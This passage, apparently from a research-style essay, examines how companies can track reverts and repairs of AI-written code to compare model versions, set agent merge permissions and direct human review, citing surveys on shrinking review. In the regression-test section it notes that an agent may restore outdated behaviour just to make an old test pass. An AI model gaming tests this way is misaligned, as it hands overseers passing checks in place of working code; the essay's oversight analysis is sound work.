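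Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the decline depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing it, errors stopped growing. Public code resembles this case more closely, because old repositories remain available. But both experiments used unfiltered output, mostly outside programming, so neither is a reliable basis for forecasts about code.

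Before code reaches a training collection, people also reject some pull requests, tests catch some mistakes, and developers later repair others. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on a random selection of agents' work left the model about as good as before, while training on work that survived until the merge seemed to improve it. This suggests that selection matters more than whether an AI wrote the code. But the experiment added only a small amount of training to a finished model, so it can't rule out harm from years of accumulated AI-written code.

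Problems that the filters miss are a bigger concern. Sun and colleagues showed that agents imitate insecure code in the project they are working on, and models may learn the same habits from insecure code in their training data. Average scores on Veracode's security tests rose during 2026, so newer models don't yet show an obvious decline, but other improvements in training could be hiding some harm.

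AI developers can use repository histories to train models on delayed outcomes. In the June 2026 version of the invoice company's repository, the 18 duplicated lines look like a good example to learn from, but by November a call to `parse_date` had replaced them. A developer who waits a year before training on new code gets many such corrections without extra work, and can also use the history to show a model which changes people had to repair. However, waiting excludes the newest code, which contains most of the AI-written code. The older code would also still contain every duplicate that hadn't yet caused a complaint.

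## Using delayed outcomes to oversee coding agents

A company can act on delayed outcomes without training a model. It can use them to decide which model its developers use, which changes an agent may merge without approval, and where human reviewers spend their time.

### The oversight loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Record which model, and which version of it, wrote each change.
2. Group the changes by version and follow every group for the same length of time.
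3. Compare how many changes in each group people later reverted or repaired, and how long the repairs took.
4. Adjust the agent's permissions, the amount of human review or the choice of model.

At the invoice company, a developer replaced the 18 copied lines on day 292. If the company had recorded authorship, it could have linked that repair to the model version that made the copy in January. It could learn almost nothing about a version from one case, but several hundred might justify a rule that a person must approve that version's changes to shared functions.

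Companies already carry out parts of the loop. Authorship tools make the first step possible, but a company without them has to reconstruct the record of who wrote the code, and Khosravani and Mockus showed that searching for bot accounts recovers little of it. Cursor compares versions of its model on live users, but over hours instead of months. In a LeadDev survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said it tracks no code review metrics.

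CodeRabbit, the AI review company that sponsored the survey, practises a version of the last step. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review gets a human reviewer until their record improves. The same rule could apply to model versions, but the complete loop, which compares versions over months, appears to be only a proposal so far.

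### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that kept unusually good records. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

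Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so it's unclear from the study how much of it came from AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

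The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

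Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that it could miss slower damage. One reason is that they divided each month's reverts by the same month's pull requests. The number of pull requests grew by roughly 9% a month, so if developers always reverted 2% of changes after six months, the measured share would be only about 1.2%. Following each month's changes as a group, as in the second step of the loop, would avoid this error.

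The study also counted reverts without tracing them to the changes they undid. The company labelled AI-written pull requests and logged each developer's use of the tools, but not which model they had used, so even this company could not have compared the later outcomes of two model versions.

### How much AI-written code goes unchecked

Other organisations also give each line less human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for AI pull requests and by 54% for the others. Part of that fall could reflect longer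 code, because the same number of comments on a larger change gives a lower rate.

Survey evidence is less precise. In the LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said reviewers understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. About 47% said their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote.

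In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which draws on 1,149 responses from October 2025, only 48% of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. This does not mean that half of AI code ships unverified, because the other 52% may check it most of the time, and a colleague or a test may catch what they miss.

In *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026), by the testing company Sauce Labs, 66% of 400 American executives and engineering leaders admitted compromising on quality or testing standards to meet a deadline. A survey by Tricentis, another testing company, found that 60% of organisations ship untested code, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code*. That figure covers all code and was 63% the year before, so it doesn't show that AI made the problem worse. The reasons did change,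 with 32% now saying they ship untested code knowingly.

Policies are also incomplete. In a survey of 831 engineers for the security company Black Duck, 97% used AI coding tools but only 30% had full governance in place (reported in Mascellino's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, 2026, and by CyberMaterial). TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) gives its main result in the title.

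Each survey found a shortage of what its sponsor sells. CodeRabbit's respondents lack review capacity, and the testing companies' respondents lack testing. A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, concluded that the bottleneck had moved to debugging and understanding code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The surveys are good evidence that incomplete checking is common, but none measures the share of AI-written code that reaches users unchecked.

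### How many changes a comparison needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether one model's changes are reverted less often than another's, and the true rates are 1.6% and 1.1%. Those were the rates for people and for Claude Code in the same open-source projects. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of changes needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

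With *p*₁ = 0.016 and *p*₂ = 0.011, *n* is about 8,350 changes per group. The number is large because reverts are rare. Even with that many changes, the company would expect only about 134 reverts in one group and 92 in the other.

The formula assumes that changes are independent, but changes to the same project share reviewers, tests and release schedules. If each project uses only one of the models, the company has to multiply *n* by

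1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of changes per project and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a project, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With 50 changes per project and a ρ of just 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and each group needs about 16,500 changes. Using both models in every project removes much of this penalty.

The time this takes depends on the organisation's size. The first two rows below use the 44.3 pull requests per developer that He and colleagues observed in April 2026. The third uses the volume in the title of a Datadog engineer's talk, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists in *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. The last assumes a model developer whose agent opens 1% of the 110 million agent pull requests that GitHub recorded in September 2026. All four rows assume an even split of changes between two models.

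| Organisation | Changes per month | Time needed if changes are independent | Time needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 10 developers | 443 | 3 years | 6 years |
| Company with 400 developers | 17,720 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Company with 10,000 pull requests a week | 43,000 | 12 days | 23 days |
| Model developer | 1.1 million | 11 hours | 22 hours |

These times cover only collecting the changes. Every organisation then has to wait for the outcomes, which takes another six months if it counts reverts within six months.

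The ten-person team can't run this comparison, because both models will be obsolete before it ends. With a year of changes, the team could reliably detect only a rise from 1.6% to about 2.7%. Measuring a more common outcome would require fewer changes. If people correct 10% of one model's changes within 30 days and 15% of the other's, the team needs about 680 changes per group to detect the difference, or three months of work. But many early corrections are harmless, so the result would be weaker evidence of lasting damage. For rare and serious failures, a small team has to rely on results from larger organisations and learn from individual cases in its own records.

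Frequent checking also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a company tests for a difference between two models every week for a year and acts the first time the result is significant at the 5% level, it has roughly a 30% chance of acting against a model that is no worse than the other. The company should decide in advance when to compare the models and how large a difference would change its policy.

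### What a model developer could publish

Model developers have enough code changes to make precise comparisons, but they often can't see what happens to those changes afterward. They can follow merged code in public repositories and their own, but most commercial code is private. To track that code, they would need customers to share counts of later repairs, which customers could do without revealing the code itself.

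Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe new models and their test results in documents called system cards or model cards. A card published on release day can't include data on how well the new model's code holds up for customers, because they haven't yet had to maintain any of it. It could include six-month results for code from the previous model, along with the number of code changes measured and how the developer identified them. It could also include six-month results from internal use of the new model, if staff had used it for that long before release.

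### Comparing the possible responses

A team can also reduce long-run damage without knowing which model causes more of it.

| Response | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated regression tests | Writing, running and updating tests | Direct, from experiments with agents |
| Random deep audits | Several hours of expert time per audit | Sound sampling theory, but little evidence on later costs |
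| Review directed at risky files | Less attention for other files | File history helps predict where developers will make changes |
| Reserved time for refactoring | Fewer new features | Indirect and mixed |
| Periods or modules without AI | Lost output, perhaps by a third | A useful comparison in principle, but hard to run well |

The evidence is strongest for regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, when agents started from code that already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of their attempts ended with all tests passing. Those tests were hidden from the agents, so agents should do much better with a suite they can run.

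Building the suite takes work, though. For 108 of the 300 real changes in that experiment, the developers had written no test that could distinguish the new behaviour from the old, so the researchers had to write their own. Teams also have to retire tests when they deliberately change a behaviour. Otherwise an agent may restore the old behaviour to make an outdated test pass.

Random audits can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the ten-person team picks 60 of its roughly 1,330 changes at random each quarter, and an experienced developer spends two hours on each, looking for copied logic and untested behaviour. The audits take about 2.5% of the team's working time. If the auditor finds no serious problems, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all its changes have a serious problem that such an audit would find. An auditor who searched the invoice software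 for other code that reads dates would have found the copy long before the British client's spreadsheet arrived.

Directed review finds more problems per hour if the team knows where to look. Gill recommends sending changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. In the LeadDev survey, however, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of developers had used AI to prioritise between changes and 13% between pull requests.

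A team that reviews only the files it considers risky will find most of its problems there, so its choice of files will seem right even if it is wrong. The copied date function, for example, was in a new file for uploading spreadsheets that had no history of trouble. Some random audits are therefore worth keeping, even when reviewing the files considered risky finds more problems per hour.

The case for reserving time to refactor is weaker. The study of Cursor linked higher complexity to slower work, but complexity scores barely predicted whether agents would fail at the next task. A team would probably gain more by refactoring code where it has had to make the same fix in several places than by trying to lower a complexity score.

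Keeping some work free of AI would restore the human baseline that is disappearing from most repositories. But if AI multiplies output by 1.5, developers working without it produce about a third less. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because one AI-free module counts as a single project, however many changes it contains. A company that only wants to choose between two models can randomly assign each suitable task to one of them. This takes almost no extra effort and prevents the harder tasks from all going to the same model.

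### Whether better models will clean up old debt

A good objection to spending much on any of this is that coding agents are improving quickly, so a team could accept some bad code now and have a much better model repair it next year. In the study of AI-written debt in open-source projects, AI commits already removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, and the best models now handle programming tasks that were out of reach in 2025.

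Evidence on larger cleanups is less encouraging, although much of it concerns older models. In Sonar's October 2025 survey, 72% of developers used AI for refactoring, but only 43% of them found it very effective, compared with 55% for writing new code. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. Age may not be the cause, since the newer repositories also used more modern technology, but agents helped least in the code most likely to have accumulated technical debt.

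More recent models still have trouble with structure. In the REFINE experiment, they removed most warnings but apparently no duplicated code. They were told to address particular warnings, though, so a broader request might have worked better.

People also may not ask AI tools to clean up code, even when doing so takes little effort. At the company that doubled its output, developers had unlimited access to AI tools and could have spent the extra capacity on old code. The number of maintenance pull requests, which include cleanup, tests and documentation, grew only as fast as pull requests overall, while bug fixes grew faster.

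Even so, waiting can be the right decision. Suppose a cleanup takes 40 hours of developers' time today, and there is a 50% chance that next year's model will reduce this to 4 hours of checking. Otherwise it will still take 40. The expected time next year is 22 hours, so waiting saves 18 hours on average. If the bad code causes less than 18 hours of extra work in the meantime, the team should wait. This doesn't apply to security flaws that an attacker could use before the cleanup, or to faults that harm customers.

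A later model also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. Suppose the invoice company had postponed all cleaning until day 200. An agent would have found one function that reads dates according to the client's country and a copy that always puts the month first. It might have merged them correctly, or kept the difference because it assumed every spreadsheet used the American order. A test for British spreadsheets would have shown that the copy was wrong. A developer could have written that test in a few minutes on day 130, while the British client's complaint was still fresh.
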